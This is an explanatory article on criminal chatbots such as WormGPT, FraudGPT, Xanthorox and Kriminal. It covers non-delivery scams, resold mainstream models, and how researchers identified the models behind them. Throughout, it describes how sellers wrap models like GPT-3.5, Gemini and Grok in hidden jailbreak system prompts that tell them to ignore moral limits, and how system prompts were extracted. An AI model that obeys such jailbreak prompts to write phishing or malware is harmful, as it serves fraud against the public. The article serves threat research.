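# Fake WormGPT services and other criminal chatbots that cheat their buyers

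## The original WormGPT and its imitators

Criminal chatbots are services that sellers advertise to criminals as answering requests that mainstream products such as ChatGPT refuse. From 2023, sellers offered them on underground forums and the messaging app Telegram under names such as WormGPT and FraudGPT. Many were fakes. Some sellers took the money and delivered nothing, and others resold a mainstream AI model under a new name.

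Criminal chatbots are still being sold. In September, Markovic (2026) reported in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* that the security company Sophos had found a service called Luciferus on sale by subscription. The original WormGPT was on sale for about six weeks, but the security company Rapid7 still lists prices for a product of that name in its 2026 survey of the market. Rapid7 warns that takedowns, fraud and rebranding make such prices volatile.

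### How the chatbots work, and why criminals wanted their own

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns patterns from large amounts of text and then writes text or code in response to requests. ChatGPT is a chat interface to such a model. Its developer, OpenAI, also sells access through an API, which lets other programs send requests to the model and receive its answers. Anyone can therefore run a chatbot with its own name and appearance without owning a model. The LLM that produces the chatbot's answers is called its backend model.

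*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a study of criminal services built on LLMs, describes two main ways to adapt a model to a task. The cheaper way leaves the model unchanged and steers it with written instructions, such as a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's first message. The other way is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and it requires suitable data and computing power. Some developers publish open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run on their own computers. A criminal who runs one of these avoids dealing with a company that could read the requests or close the account.

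Developers of mainstream models train them to refuse requests for help with malware or fraud. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model answer such requests anyway, often by telling it to play a character who has no rules. *Hype vs. Reality*, a study of criminal forums by Sancho and Ciancaglini for the security company Trend Micro, describes how OpenAI keeps disabling jailbreaks and forum users keep writing new ones. The refusals were a nuisance to these users. Sophos' *Cybercriminals can’t agree on GPTs* reports that the administrator of XSS, a Russian-language crime forum, installed a chatbot there that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. It refused to tell members how to write malware, and one member tried without success to jailbreak it.

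Some criminals also feared that their questions would identify them. Sophos found a Breach Forums user wondering whether police could see ChatGPT queries, and who would be the first person caught that way. A user of the Russian-language forum Exploit thought Microsoft might be using criminals' code to improve its antivirus products. Sellers addressed this fear. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) reproduces an advertisement from early 2023, with the product's name removed, whose wording closely matches WormGPT's. The seller offered an alternative to ChatGPT for "all sorts of illegal stuff" and promised that buyers could break the law without anyone tracing them.

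### WormGPT on sale

In March 2023 a user of Hack Forums, a large English-language forum, announced under the alias "Last" that he was developing WormGPT. He had already sold malware, including a program that stole data and logged keystrokes. Sales opened in June. *What Happened to WormGPT and What Are Cybercriminals Using Now?* (Baron and Wojtyla, 2024) gives the date as the 28th. A subscription cost €100 a month or €550 a year, and a private setup cost €5,000. The security company Trustwave also recorded monthly prices from €60 and a second version, for yearly subscribers only, that let users switch between models. By 14 July, Last was also advertising on Exploit.

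WormGPT drew wider attention after a test by SlashNext, a company that sells protection against fraudulent email. Security Boulevard's *WormGPT* (2023) republishes SlashNext's July post about the test, written by the former criminal hacker Daniel Kelley. SlashNext got access through a forum and asked the chatbot for an email pressuring an account manager to pay a fraudulent invoice. This kind of fraud, in which the sender poses as a colleague or supplier, is called business email compromise. Kelley judged the result "remarkably persuasive" and "strategically cunning". The post contains only that one email, and SlashNext did not report putting the same request to ChatGPT. It also did not try the email on any readers, so the test showed little more than that WormGPT could produce usable text at the time.

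Baron and Wojtyla counted more than 100 news websites that then covered the service. Criminals showed less interest than that coverage suggested. Hughes and colleagues searched a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million forum and chat posts and found fewer than 25 threads discussing WormGPT at any one time, though a thread can hold many posts.

On 8 August the reporter Brian Krebs published an interview with the seller. Krebs on Security (2023) traced the seller's alias, Last, through older usernames to Rafael Morais, a 23-year-old programmer in Portugal. Morais said that roughly 200 customers had paid, that other coders had done about two thirds of the work, and that he wanted WormGPT to become a respectable tool. He said the service now blocked questions about ransomware and financial crime, and that he was working on blocking business email compromise too. In late July, however, he had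 assured a forum user that malware written with WormGPT would almost certainly escape most antivirus programs. He was telling the press and his customers different things, which affects how far to trust his account of the technology.

He closed the project the same day. In his final post he blamed the media attention, described WormGPT as "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT", and said a well-known jailbreak would work at least as well. Sophos found one customer complaining that his licence had stopped working, and users on two forums who said the whole project had been a scam.

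Payments continued after WormGPT closed. Lin and colleagues attributed one Bitcoin and one Ethereum address to WormGPT. The two addresses received 84 payments, worth $28,325, between 20 July and 12 September, the final one five weeks after Last announced the closure. Last may have kept collecting money, or some of it may have gone to an impostor, since Kaspersky, a security company, later found websites selling fake access to WormGPT.

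### Was WormGPT a custom model?

Sancho and Ciancaglini concluded from the seller's statements that WormGPT was "most likely" the only real custom LLM on Hack Forums, meaning a model that its seller had trained for the purpose. In his forum thread, the seller insisted that WormGPT was fully customised and did not depend on jailbreaking ChatGPT. He told Krebs that the model was GPT-J 6B, an open-weight model with six billion parameters that the research group EleutherAI had released in 2021. He said that a very large dataset set WormGPT apart, but he would not discuss where the models behind the service came from. Sancho and Ciancaglini inferred that he had fine-tuned GPT-J, and noted that nobody knew on what data.

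None of the outsiders who wrote about WormGPT in 2023 and 2024 reported examining the model itself. SlashNext had access but published only the chatbot's answers, and its post said the model was "allegedly" trained on malware data. Trustwave had only the pictures in the seller's advertisements and said it could not rule out that they were fake. Lin and colleagues paid a WormGPT website and never received access. Someone would have needed the model's files, or at least a view of where the service sent its customers' requests, to establish what model WormGPT used.

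So the case for a custom model rests on the seller's word and some plausibility. GPT-J was free to download, and the three months between announcement and launch would have been enough to fine-tune one model of that size. But the seller advertised a choice of "multiple AI models", which a single fine-tuned GPT-J would not provide. He also told Krebs that anyone testing WormGPT would find "no difference" from other uncensored AI, or from ChatGPT with a jailbreak. That remark and the closing post read almost like admissions that the service was a jailbroken ChatGPT, but he may equally have been comparing results, and by then he had good reason to make his product sound harmless.

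Later writers disagree about whether WormGPT was a custom model or a jailbroken one. Baron and Wojtyla call it the only real LLM developed specifically for cybercriminals. Hughes and colleagues, working from forum posts, describe it as a jailbroken model. Lin and colleagues group it with fine-tuned services when they discuss prices, but leave its technical basis blank in their overview of the services. Even if WormGPT ran on GPT-J, it would have been a custom model only if it was fine-tuned, and only the seller has vouched for that.

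### The imitators of July and August 2023

A similar service, CodeGPT, was on sale before WormGPT. Lin and colleagues found a Hack Forums listing for it dated 12 April 2023, priced at ten of the forum's own tokens. The number of listings they tracked rose from two to 12 in July and August, after WormGPT became famous. Sellers advertised their products by comparing them with WormGPT. WolfGPT's seller claimed that it outclassed both WormGPT and ChatGPT, and EscapeGPT's seller promised better performance than WormGPT for less money.

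In the table, the prices of WolfGPT, BadGPT, BLACKHATGPT and EscapeGPT come from Lin and colleagues, and the rest from Sancho and Ciancaglini.

| Service | Advertised in 2023 | Price |
|---|---|---|
| FraudGPT | July | $90 a month |
| DarkBARD | July | $100 a month |
| DarkBERT | July | $110 a month |
| DarkGPT | July | $200 for life |
| WolfGPT | July | $150 |
| XXXGPT | July | $90 a month |
| Evil-GPT | August | $10 |
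| BadGPT | August | $120 a month |
| BLACKHATGPT | August | $199 a month |
| EscapeGPT | August | $64.98 a month |

Trustwave saw FraudGPT advertised for $90 to $200 a month on different boards under the same seller's nickname. It could not tell whether the prices varied because of the boards' fees, greed or someone impersonating the seller. Lin and colleagues recorded DarkBERT at $90 and DarkBARD at $80.

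The first four services in the table all appeared on one Telegram channel, Cashflow Cartel, whose administrator claimed to be only a reseller. The channel's first posts, on 22 July, gave no product name but already claimed more than 3,000 successful users. The offers disappeared from the channel during August. Sancho and Ciancaglini thought it very unlikely that the services ran on four new models, since building even one custom model would take a dedicated team months and each would have its own computing costs. They could find no proof that any of the four worked, only promotional material and demonstration videos. The DarkBERT offered on Telegram probably had no connection with the real DarkBERT, a research model that a company had trained on text from the dark web for its own use.

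### What a buyer could receive

A buyer who answered one of these advertisements might get a custom model, a wrapper or nothing at all.

WormGPT's seller claimed to offer a custom model. To supply one, a seller downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on his own examples and runs it on computers he controls or rents. The buyer's requests go only to the seller, so no AI company can refuse them, log them or cut off the service, but the seller can read everything the buyer types.

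A wrapper is a service that puts its own name and interface on someone else's model. Usually, the seller's program adds a jailbreak to the customer's request, sends both through an API to a mainstream model, and shows the answer under the criminal brand. The chatbot works, but the requests still pass through the model's provider, which the customer hoped to avoid, and the refusals return whenever the provider blocks the jailbreak. Baron and Wojtyla report that some supposed rivals of WormGPT answered criminal requests by saying they were unable to perform illegal activities. Other wrappers run on open-weight models that someone else has stripped of refusals. Investigators later identified several backend models by reading source code, watching network traffic or getting the chatbots to reveal their instructions.

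Selling a wrapper as a new model is deceptive, but the wrapper can still be worth buying. Evil-GPT appeared to need an OpenAI key, the code that identifies a paying API customer, so it was probably only a link to OpenAI's models. Sancho and Ciancaglini take up a forum user's point that it might still be a bargain at $10 if it came with a key in someone else's name, an up-to-date jailbreak and a connection that hid the user's location.

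In a non-delivery scam, the buyer pays, usually in cryptocurrency, and never gets access. Before paying, customers had little evidence to distinguish this scam from the other two, because every seller could post the same kind of screenshots and boasts. Price didn't help either, since XXXGPT and FraudGPT both cost $90 a month. Lin and colleagues obtained a working copy of XXXGPT and found that it ran on GPT-3.5, but they paid for FraudGPT and received nothing.

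## Sellers who took payment and delivered nothing

A seller who never intends to deliver doesn't need a chatbot, only a storefront with prices, boasts, screenshots and a name buyers already know, such as WormGPT. Setting one up takes little work. Lin and colleagues found WormGPT and FraudGPT on sale through ready-made shop pages that collect cryptocurrency, and BLACKHATGPT through an ordinary web host. The seller may promise a trial but asks for payment before it starts. The buyer sends cryptocurrency, which no bank can recover, and never receives login details. At least one seller then asked for another payment to get past the login page.

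### Fake WormGPT shops

Kaspersky's *WormGPT-mimicking phishing scams surface on the Darknet*, a press release of 29 September 2023, is an early report of such shops. It describes websites and advertisements, on dark-web forums and in Telegram channels, that appeared to offer fake access to WormGPT. The sites differed in design and price. Some accepted cryptocurrency, as the original seller had, and others accepted credit cards or bank transfers. Some advertised a trial version that opened only after the buyer had paid. Kaspersky likened the sites to phishing pages, which imitate a trusted brand to get visitors' money or personal data.

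Kaspersky's analyst Alisa Kulishenko called the evidence indirect and said nobody could identify such sites with absolute certainty. The company did not report paying any of them and gave no count of victims or losses. Kaspersky's British version, *Suspected phishing that mimics WormGPT surfaces on the Darknet* (2023), came out two days earlier and adds that WormGPT's real developers had warned buyers and shared tips for checking an offer. Their warning is better evidence than the varied web design because they knew which shops were theirs, although they had an interest in discouraging competitors. Neither version mentions that WormGPT had closed on 8 August. Any shop still taking orders in September was selling either an imitation or a service that its maker had abandoned.

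Kaspersky's finding concerned imitations of WormGPT, and the company did not claim that most criminal chatbots were fake. It called the original WormGPT "an effective tool for cybercriminals" but did not report testing it.

### What researchers received when they paid

Lin and colleagues produced stronger evidence by trying to buy the products. They found 14 services advertised on underground forums and markets, and first asked each seller for a free copy, which some sellers hand out in the hope of a good review. They obtained nine services, two for free and seven by purchase.

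The researchers also paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT and received nothing. On all three websites, the sellers had promised to email access automatically once the cryptocurrency payment went through. The seller of DarkBERT became alarmed when the researchers asked what it could do and how well it performed, and refused to sell. The researchers did not obtain DarkBARD either.

Some sellers suspected the researchers of working in security, which may explain the refusal. It doesn't explain the three failed purchases well, because an automatic email should not depend on what the seller thinks of the buyer. A technical fault could have stopped any one delivery, but this is unlikely for WormGPT and FraudGPT, since other buyers also complained of being cheated. The case against BLACKHATGPT is weaker. *Back to the Hype* (Ciancaglini and Sancho, 2024) traced its demonstration video to a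 working wrapper, so its seller may have had a product but failed to deliver it.

Three of the ten payments brought nothing. That is too small a sample to give a fraud rate for the market, and the researchers' experience may have been better than a typical buyer's. The failed purchases included WormGPT and FraudGPT, the names a newcomer was most likely to have read about. The advertisements carried no reports of fraud. The complaints that Lin and colleagues cite were in other Hack Forums threads, one about whether FraudGPT was any good and another about WormGPT's closure.

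### How much money did WormGPT take?

Lin and colleagues attributed $28,325 to WormGPT and called the sum "staggering". That figure is probably too high, and some or all of the money may have gone to imitators.

The researchers reported the payments in both coins and dollars, but the two amounts do not match. CoinMarketCap's *Historical Snapshot* (2023) lists prices of $25,832 for one bitcoin and $1,617 for one ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, on 10 September 2023, two days before the last payment. The final column of the table converts the coin amounts to dollars at those prices.

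| Currency | Payments | Coins received | Dollar value in the study | Value at 10 September prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 27 | 0.2414 | $26,783 | $6,236 |
| Ether | 57 | 2.4116 | $1,542 | $3,899 |
| Total | 84 | | $28,325 | $10,135 |

Using another date within the period would not remove the discrepancy. Bitcoin traded at around $30,000 until mid-August, according to Fortune's *September is often a bad month for Bitcoin* (2023), which would make the bitcoins worth about $7,200. For the study's dollar values to be right, one bitcoin would have had to cost about $111,000 and one ether only about $640.

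The dollar values look like the prices of single coins. On 12 October 2023, the day the researchers finished collecting advertisements, bitcoin traded between $26,558 and $26,921 (StatMuse), a range that includes $26,783. The other value, $1,542, is within 4% of the $1,600 that Quiroz-Gutierrez (2023) reported for one ether in mid-September. This is an inference, and the error could instead be in the coin amounts.

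The payment sizes, however, suggest that the coin amounts are more reliable than the dollar total. Lin and colleagues say they checked that the payments matched the selling prices. At September exchange rates, the average ether payment was about $68, close to the €60 that Trustwave recorded as the lowest monthly price. The study's dollar total would make the average $27, well below any recorded price for WormGPT. Receipts were therefore more likely about $10,000 than $28,000, although Lin and colleagues repeated the higher figure in their slides for the USENIX Security conference in August 2024.

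It is also unclear who received the money. The researchers tied the two addresses to the name WormGPT but did not explain how they knew the addresses belonged to the original seller. The payments continued for five weeks after he closed the project, and the storefront was still up in June 2024. Its title mentioned a fourth version of WormGPT, but Trustwave had recorded only two versions while the original seller ran the project, so an imitator probably ran the page. If the researchers took the addresses from it, the imitator probably also received the payments.

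The web addresses in the study's reference list show that the WormGPT and FraudGPT storefronts used the same payment server. One person may have run both, but a company renting space on the server to many shops would explain the shared server equally well.

### FraudGPT, DarkBERT and DarkBARD

Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, also tried to buy FraudGPT. Its *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* describes long negotiations with a seller called CanadianKingpin12, who finally supplied a username and password for a FraudGPT site on the dark web. The login did not work, and the seller then asked for cryptocurrency in exchange for a "crack", software to bypass the login page. Someone who controlled a working service could have issued a new password. Cisco Talos concluded that the seller had no product, and several other buyers confirmed that CanadianKingpin12 had cheated them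 too.

*Surging Hype*, Sancho and Ciancaglini's mid-2024 update, names the same seller as the source of all four products on the Telegram channel Cashflow Cartel, including DarkBERT. The channel began offering products by name on 27 July 2023, but its advertisements did not make clear what each one did. According to the update, a single post offered all four, and it disappeared after a week.

Before that update, Trend Micro's researchers had changed their minds about what the advertised services really were. In August 2023, Sancho and Ciancaglini thought the four were most likely wrappers that used stolen accounts to reach ChatGPT or Google's Bard. They suspected DarkGPT was just a script for jailbreaking ChatGPT, which would fit its single payment for lifetime use.

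In spring 2024 Ciancaglini and Sancho listed FraudGPT among offers that looked like scams but could have been botched projects. Its advertisement described its abilities and even the size of its training data, but they said such offers came without demonstrations or other evidence. Yet in 2023 they had noted demonstration videos from FraudGPT's seller on other forums. Those videos would not have proved the product was genuine, since a seller can film any chatbot under a new logo. By mid-2024 they thought that the similarity of the four products and the post's quick disappearance pointed to a scam.

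Attempted purchases are better evidence than the advertisements. Two research teams tried to get access to FraudGPT and failed, and other buyers reported the same. Someone else may still have sold a working chatbot under that name, since Trustwave could not rule out that others were impersonating its seller. There is less evidence about DarkBERT and DarkBARD, only one refused sale and some complaints on a forum.

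In its survey of four crime forums, published in November 2023, Sophos found users accusing FraudGPT's seller of running a scam, as others had accused WormGPT's seller. Some also called the developers of other new chatbots scammers. One XSS user asked whether XXXGPT's seller was offering anything more than a jailbreak prompt, and a Hack Forums user warned against paying for "basic gpt jailbreaks".

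Not all of these users said they had received nothing. Some objected to paying for a trick they could copy for free, and the WormGPT customer whose licence stopped working had presumably had access before. Sophos cautioned that the posts did not represent criminals in general. AI was a minor topic on these forums. Two of the four had fewer than 100 posts about it, compared with almost 1,000 about cryptocurrencies over a comparable period.

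### The names return

The names stayed in use after the Telegram offers disappeared. Lin and colleagues found DarkBERT and DarkBARD on the dark-web markets Abacus and Kingdom, and dated their release there to August 2023. By mid-2024, Sancho and Ciancaglini had seen both DarkBERT and WormGPT on sale again. Criminal shops offered an "original", an "advanced" and an "ultimate" WormGPT without explaining how they differed. The researchers could not tell whether the new versions came from the old project or only used its name. They had still not seen a real criminal LLM on the market, and judged that most of the advertisements were for jailbroken mainstream models or were outright scams.

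In *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, their review of 2025, Ciancaglini and Sancho thought it extremely unlikely that any of the newer services came from the original WormGPT. They found several Telegram channels using the name, as well as chatbots using it on FlowGPT, a site where anyone can publish a customised chatbot.

One group set up a WormGPT website to seek investment instead of selling subscriptions. The group promised a "next-generation unconstrained LLM" and claimed to have raised more than $3 million from 147 investors. That would average over $20,000 per investor, and the total would be about 100 times the $28,325 that Lin and colleagues attributed to WormGPT. Ciancaglini and Sancho had not verified the claim and suspected it might be another deception. The claim may have been meant to attract more investors, since a long list of earlier investors makes a project look safer.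 People who pay for a model still in development may also take a long time to realise that nobody is building it.

### Why criminals are easy to cheat

Underground markets have ways to protect buyers, such as sellers' records, but these did little for people buying chatbots. Lin and colleagues found that most of the chatbot sellers had opened their accounts after February 2023 and seemed to use them mainly to advertise chatbots. WormGPT's seller had the oldest account, from January 2021, which made his name useful to impersonators.

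Buyers can also ask for a free copy, but only three of the 14 services offered one. Another protection is escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the buyer receives the goods. DXC Technology's *FraudGPT AI chatbot now for sale* lists round-the-clock escrow among FraudGPT's advertised services. The storefront that Lin and colleagues used still took their money and delivered nothing.

A careful buyer also risks looking like an investigator. The researchers lost their chance to buy DarkBERT by asking how well it worked, a question any sensible customer would ask. Evasive answers do not prove fraud, because people selling working criminal tools have reason to be secretive. A sudden closure is just as hard to interpret. The seller of the original WormGPT blamed the press when he shut it down, and a swindler who disappears with his customers' money can give the same excuse.

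Cheated buyers can do little except complain on a forum. If they went to the police, they would have to admit that they had tried to buy a tool for crime, and they might have to admit the same to their bank to dispute a card payment. Those who paid by credit card at one of the shops Kaspersky found had also given their card details to a suspected scammer. The original seller had no legal way to stop others from using WormGPT's name, and after he left, nobody could reliably tell buyers which shops were fake.

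## Services that resold mainstream models under a new name

Buyers who did receive a working chatbot usually got a wrapper around someone else's model. Lin and colleagues identified the backend models of seven services they had obtained in 2023, and none of the sellers had built the model they used.

### The path of a request

Kriminal, a service on sale in 2026, charges 10 cents a message or up to $99 a month. The seller's program sends each request to xAI, the company behind the Grok models, along with a hidden system prompt written to get around refusals. xAI uses the seller's key to identify which account to bill, and Grok's answer appears on a chat page under Kriminal's name.

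ThreatDown, the business arm of the security company Malwarebytes, traces this path through other ordinary companies in *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*. It found that Google hosts the site, Cloudflare carries its traffic and NowPayments handles its cryptocurrency payments. Each company sees only its own part of the operation. NowPayments can see that someone paid but not what for, and xAI receives the requests under the seller's account, not the customers' names. Grok's terms forbid jailbreaking it and reselling its output, according to SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026), so xAI would have grounds to close the account. By August it had not said publicly whether it had.

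### Open and disguised wrappers

Some sellers openly sold access to jailbroken mainstream models, a trade that Ciancaglini and Sancho named jailbreak-as-a-service in 2024. The seller offers an anonymous connection to the model, promises privacy and keeps the jailbreak up to date. Sellers advertised EscapeGPT and LoopGPT as working jailbreaks of models such as GPT-3 and GPT-4. LoopGPT ran on FlowGPT, where its maker only had to choose a model and write a system prompt.

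BLACKHATGPT's seller claimed to have a new criminal model and published videos of it writing malicious code and scam scripts. When Ciancaglini and Sancho visited a web address shown in one video, they found only a chat page that sent a jailbreak prompt to OpenAI's API.

An honest wrapper still offers customers some privacy and saves them work. The AI company's records show the seller's account instead of the customer's, though the company still receives each request and the seller may know how the customer paid. The customer also doesn't have to find a new jailbreak each time the company blocks an old one.

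A buyer in 2023 was paying mostly for anonymity and upkeep, because similar jailbreaks and chatbots were available for free. Lin and colleagues recovered enough of EscapeGPT's hidden prompt to see that it resembled one published online, and found that public jailbreaks could produce malicious content very similar to that of the paid services. They also found 198 free chatbots on FlowGPT and a similar site, Poe, that would produce malicious code, phishing emails or scam pages. Of these, 174 ran on GPT-3.5.

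### How researchers identified the backend models

Evil-GPT and WolfGPT came as source code, so Lin and colleagues could read it to see which model each program called. For chatbots on the sellers' own websites, they recorded the traffic between the browser and the site. EscapeGPT's traffic included the name GPT-3.5 in one field and the name of a jailbreak in another. XXXGPT had a demonstration copy on Poe, where a chatbot's page lists the model it uses.

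The researchers had clues about which models EscapeGPT, DarkGPT and FreedomGPT used, but they could not be sure because they could reach the models only through the sellers' servers. They therefore trained a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, to recognise a model from its answers. The six candidates were GPT-3.5, OpenAI's older Davinci-002 and Davinci-003, and the open-weight models GPT-J, Pygmalion-13B and Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored. The researchers sent each candidate 20 requests for malicious code at 21 settings of "temperature", which controls how much chance affects the choice of words, and ran every combination six times. Six queries failed, leaving 15,114 answers.

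They converted the text and code in each answer into numbers and trained a neural network to identify the model that had written it. On answers it had not been trained on, the network had a precision and recall of 0.87, meaning that about 87% of the answers it assigned to a model came from that model, and it recognised about 87% of each model's answers.

A classifier like this always picks one of its candidates, so it would have matched a service running on a seventh model to one of the six. A seller's hidden prompt might also change the style of the answers enough to mislead it. But for all three services, the result matched the clues the researchers already had. GPT-J, the model that WormGPT's seller said he used, was among the candidates, but the researchers never got access to WormGPT, so they had no answers to test.

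The table lists what they found and whether each service still worked in March 2024.

| Service | Backend model | Evidence | March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadGPT | GPT-3.5 | Network traffic | Website closed |
| XXXGPT | GPT-3.5 | Hosting page | Working |
| EscapeGPT | GPT-3.5 | Network traffic, classifier | Website closed |
| Evil-GPT | Davinci-003 | Source code | Stopped |
| WolfGPT | Davinci-002 | Source code | Stopped |
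| DarkGPT | Davinci-003 | Seller's chat page, classifier | Stopped |
| FreedomGPT | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | Published code, classifier | Working |

OpenAI retired both Davinci models on 4 January 2024, and Lin and colleagues attribute the end of WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT to that decision. The closures suggest that the services relied on OpenAI's models, because a seller running his own model would have had no reason to close when OpenAI withdrew two of its products. The researchers do not give the day on which each service stopped, however, so the timing matches only loosely. The closures add more to the evidence about DarkGPT, whose model the researchers had inferred from the seller's own statement and the classifier, than to the evidence about WolfGPT and Evil-GPT, whose source code had already shown which models they used.

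Evil-GPT and WolfGPT gave paying customers access to Davinci models that OpenAI rented out itself, and added no jailbreak. Lin and colleagues class these models as uncensored, meaning that they would produce harmful content without any special prompt.

### Xanthorox

Xanthorox was a more ambitious disguise. Its creator announced it on a private Telegram channel in October 2024 and advertised it on dark-web forums from February 2025. He said he had built its models himself and ran it on his own servers, without relying on any API from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. He also promised that nobody else would see customers' data. Yet he promoted it on YouTube and GitHub and described it as a tool for security research.

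Access cost $300 a month, payable only in cryptocurrency, or $2,500 a year for a package that included fine-tuning. Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* reports that the monthly price had risen from $200 and that the creator had sold at least 13 subscriptions. At those monthly prices, 13 subscriptions would bring in between $2,600 and $3,900 a month.

Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo tested the Xanthorox chatbot for Trend Micro in *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*. They asked for a program that would decrypt and run a hidden piece of attack code, and for a tool to make JavaScript harder for people and security software to read. Xanthorox produced both, with clear comments and instructions. The researchers called the code effective but did not report trying it against antivirus products. The chatbot also offered to write code for sorting through the data that two well-known password-stealing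 programs collect.

It did much worse as a source of information. The page's switch for internet access only produced an error message. The chatbot could not search for a target, read criminal forums or supply stolen card numbers, and it did not know about fairly recent software vulnerabilities. The researchers did not test phishing sites because the owner threatened to close the account of anyone who made one. They also could not test Agentex, a separate product that was supposed to turn a written request for ransomware into a finished program.

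Xanthorox readily output its system prompt, which told the model to ignore moral limits and play a flirtatious female character. The same text appeared on several attempts, sometimes unprompted. Sancho and colleagues wondered why anyone would need to jailbreak a model they had built and controlled. A seller who ran his own machines could have started from a free model from which others had already removed the refusals.

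When the researchers asked the chatbot which model it was, it repeatedly named Google's Gemini Pro. This suggested that it wasn't running on private servers, since Google runs Gemini models only on its own infrastructure and calls its downloadable models Gemma. The chatbot also said it could handle 72,000 tokens, or pieces of text, at once, so the researchers inferred that it was an early version, Gemini Pro 1.0.

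Such answers are weak evidence because a language model cannot reliably inspect itself and may repeat a name from its training data or the seller's instructions. The figure of 72,000 tokens and the description of the fine-tuning data also came from the chatbot, so the exact version and the extent of any fine-tuning remain uncertain. A system prompt is better evidence because the model can copy it directly from its input. Lin and colleagues tried a similar extraction on 143 chatbots whose prompts were already public, and it succeeded for 93%. But a recovered prompt shows only what the seller wrote, which may not name the model.

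Trend Micro shared its findings with Google, which could check its own records and confirmed that Xanthorox "was accessing our models" in violation of Google's rules. In February 2026 the Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that Xanthorox ran on several commercial and third-party products, including Gemini, rather than a custom AI. Its creator had assembled the rest from open-source tools such as LibreChat and Open WebUI. Google disabled all the accounts and projects it could link to the service.

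The creator had already undermined his claim by admitting on Telegram, according to Scientific American, that he was using versions of Claude and DeepSeek and struggling with the limits of his hardware. He could have run DeepSeek's published models himself, but Anthropic does not release Claude for download.

Dependence on Google may also explain why Xanthorox could do so little. Sancho and colleagues suggest that visits to malicious websites would have made the account easier to detect, so the creator had reason to leave out web browsing. Closing the accounts did not remove the brand from the market. Rapid7 still showed a price list for Xanthorox in June 2026, though this does not prove that buyers would get a working chatbot.

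### New WormGPTs and KawaiiGPT

Two of the later services that borrowed WormGPT's name were also built on existing models. *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025) describes tests of both for the network security company Cato Networks. A seller called xzin0vich advertised one on BreachForums in October 2024, and a seller called keanu advertised the other there in February 2025. Customers used both through Telegram, where xzin0vich's channel had about 7,500 members. In the tests, both chatbots wrote a phishing email and a script for collecting Windows passwords.

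Keanu's chatbot identified its model as Grok and disclosed its system prompt. A few days later, the prompt had changed and included instructions not to reveal it. Simonovich concluded that keanu was using Grok's API with a jailbreak. This is plausible, but it is based on the chatbot's answers, and Simonovich reports no confirmation from xAI.

The system prompt of xzin0vich's chatbot included an instruction not to answer like the standard version of Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral AI. This suggests that the chatbot ran on Mixtral, because a seller would have little reason to write that instruction for a different model, although he might have copied the prompt from someone else. The chatbot also gave correct details of Mixtral's internal design, but these are limited evidence because Mistral published them and another model could have learned them. Mixtral is open-weight,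 so the seller might have run it on his own machines instead of renting it.

KawaiiGPT, which appeared in July 2025, was free to download from GitHub. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, set it up in under five minutes and got it to write a phishing email and basic attack scripts. Its maker said it was a custom model and not a jailbreak of a public API. Unit 42 neither confirmed nor rejected this claim, but counted KawaiiGPT among "purpose-built models". Ciancaglini and Sancho describe it as a wrapper that relies on DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi-K2. The quick installation on an ordinary computer fits a wrapper better than a custom model, since a small program that forwards requests doesn't need powerful hardware.

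Unit 42 also tested a service that it called WormGPT 4, on sale from September 2025 for $50 a month or $220 for lifetime access. The service produced a script that would encrypt a victim's PDF files. Its developers would neither confirm nor deny that they were using a jailbreak, and Unit 42 did not identify the underlying model.

### Claims and tests in 2026

Kriminal's seller told forum users that it was "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API". ThreatDown disproved this with code that Kriminal's website sends to every visitor's browser. The code lists Grok as the main engine for all chats, next to a link to the page where the operators top up their xAI account. It also lists OpenRouter, a company that passes requests to many models, as the source of Mistral Large and Llama 3.3.

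When ThreatDown asked, the chatbot identified its model as Grok 4, but the code lists versions of Grok 3. This mismatch is a good reason to trust the code more. The code also mentions Anthropic's Claude, for long documents. In *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*, Todd treats that link as less certain, because the code does not show how Kriminal gets access to Claude and the chatbot's answers did not confirm it.

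On its homepage, Kriminal claimed more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages. Nobody has verified either number. If both were right, the average user had sent about eight messages, while the cheapest paid plan allows around 200 a month.

The public account of MessiahGPT concerns its marketing. *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware* (Ticong, 2026) relays the security company Trellix's description of an "uncensored" service offered to criminals for these purposes and for exploiting data breaches. Such advertising does not show which model the service runs on or whether the chatbot can do what is promised.

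Luciferus may be an exception to the pattern of wrappers. A user called Optimus_Prime advertised it on Exploit in August 2026 as a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. Markovic reports that Sophos could not verify this and thought, with low confidence, that it was built on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Sophos asked the cheapest version for a simple program to control someone else's computer remotely. The chatbot supplied code, but Sophos did not run it, so it is unclear whether the code works. The forum advertisement listed plans at $35 to $75 a month, while the website listed them at about $22 to $47.

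### Renting a model or running one

Sancho and colleagues argue that criminal sellers keep using wrappers because models they run themselves cannot match those of the major providers in quality, speed or cost. Building a competitive model from scratch is still too expensive for a seller with a few dozen customers. The Sophos researchers who examined Luciferus were sceptical of "proprietary" models for the same reason.

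A seller can run a model without building one, and the models available for download have improved a great deal. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and made its files public on 4 November. The best commercial models are still better, but that matters less to a seller whose customers want phishing emails and ordinary malware. If Xanthorox really ran on Gemini Pro 1.0, a model from 2023, its creator was charging $300 a month in 2025 for a model far weaker than the open-weight models of late 2026.

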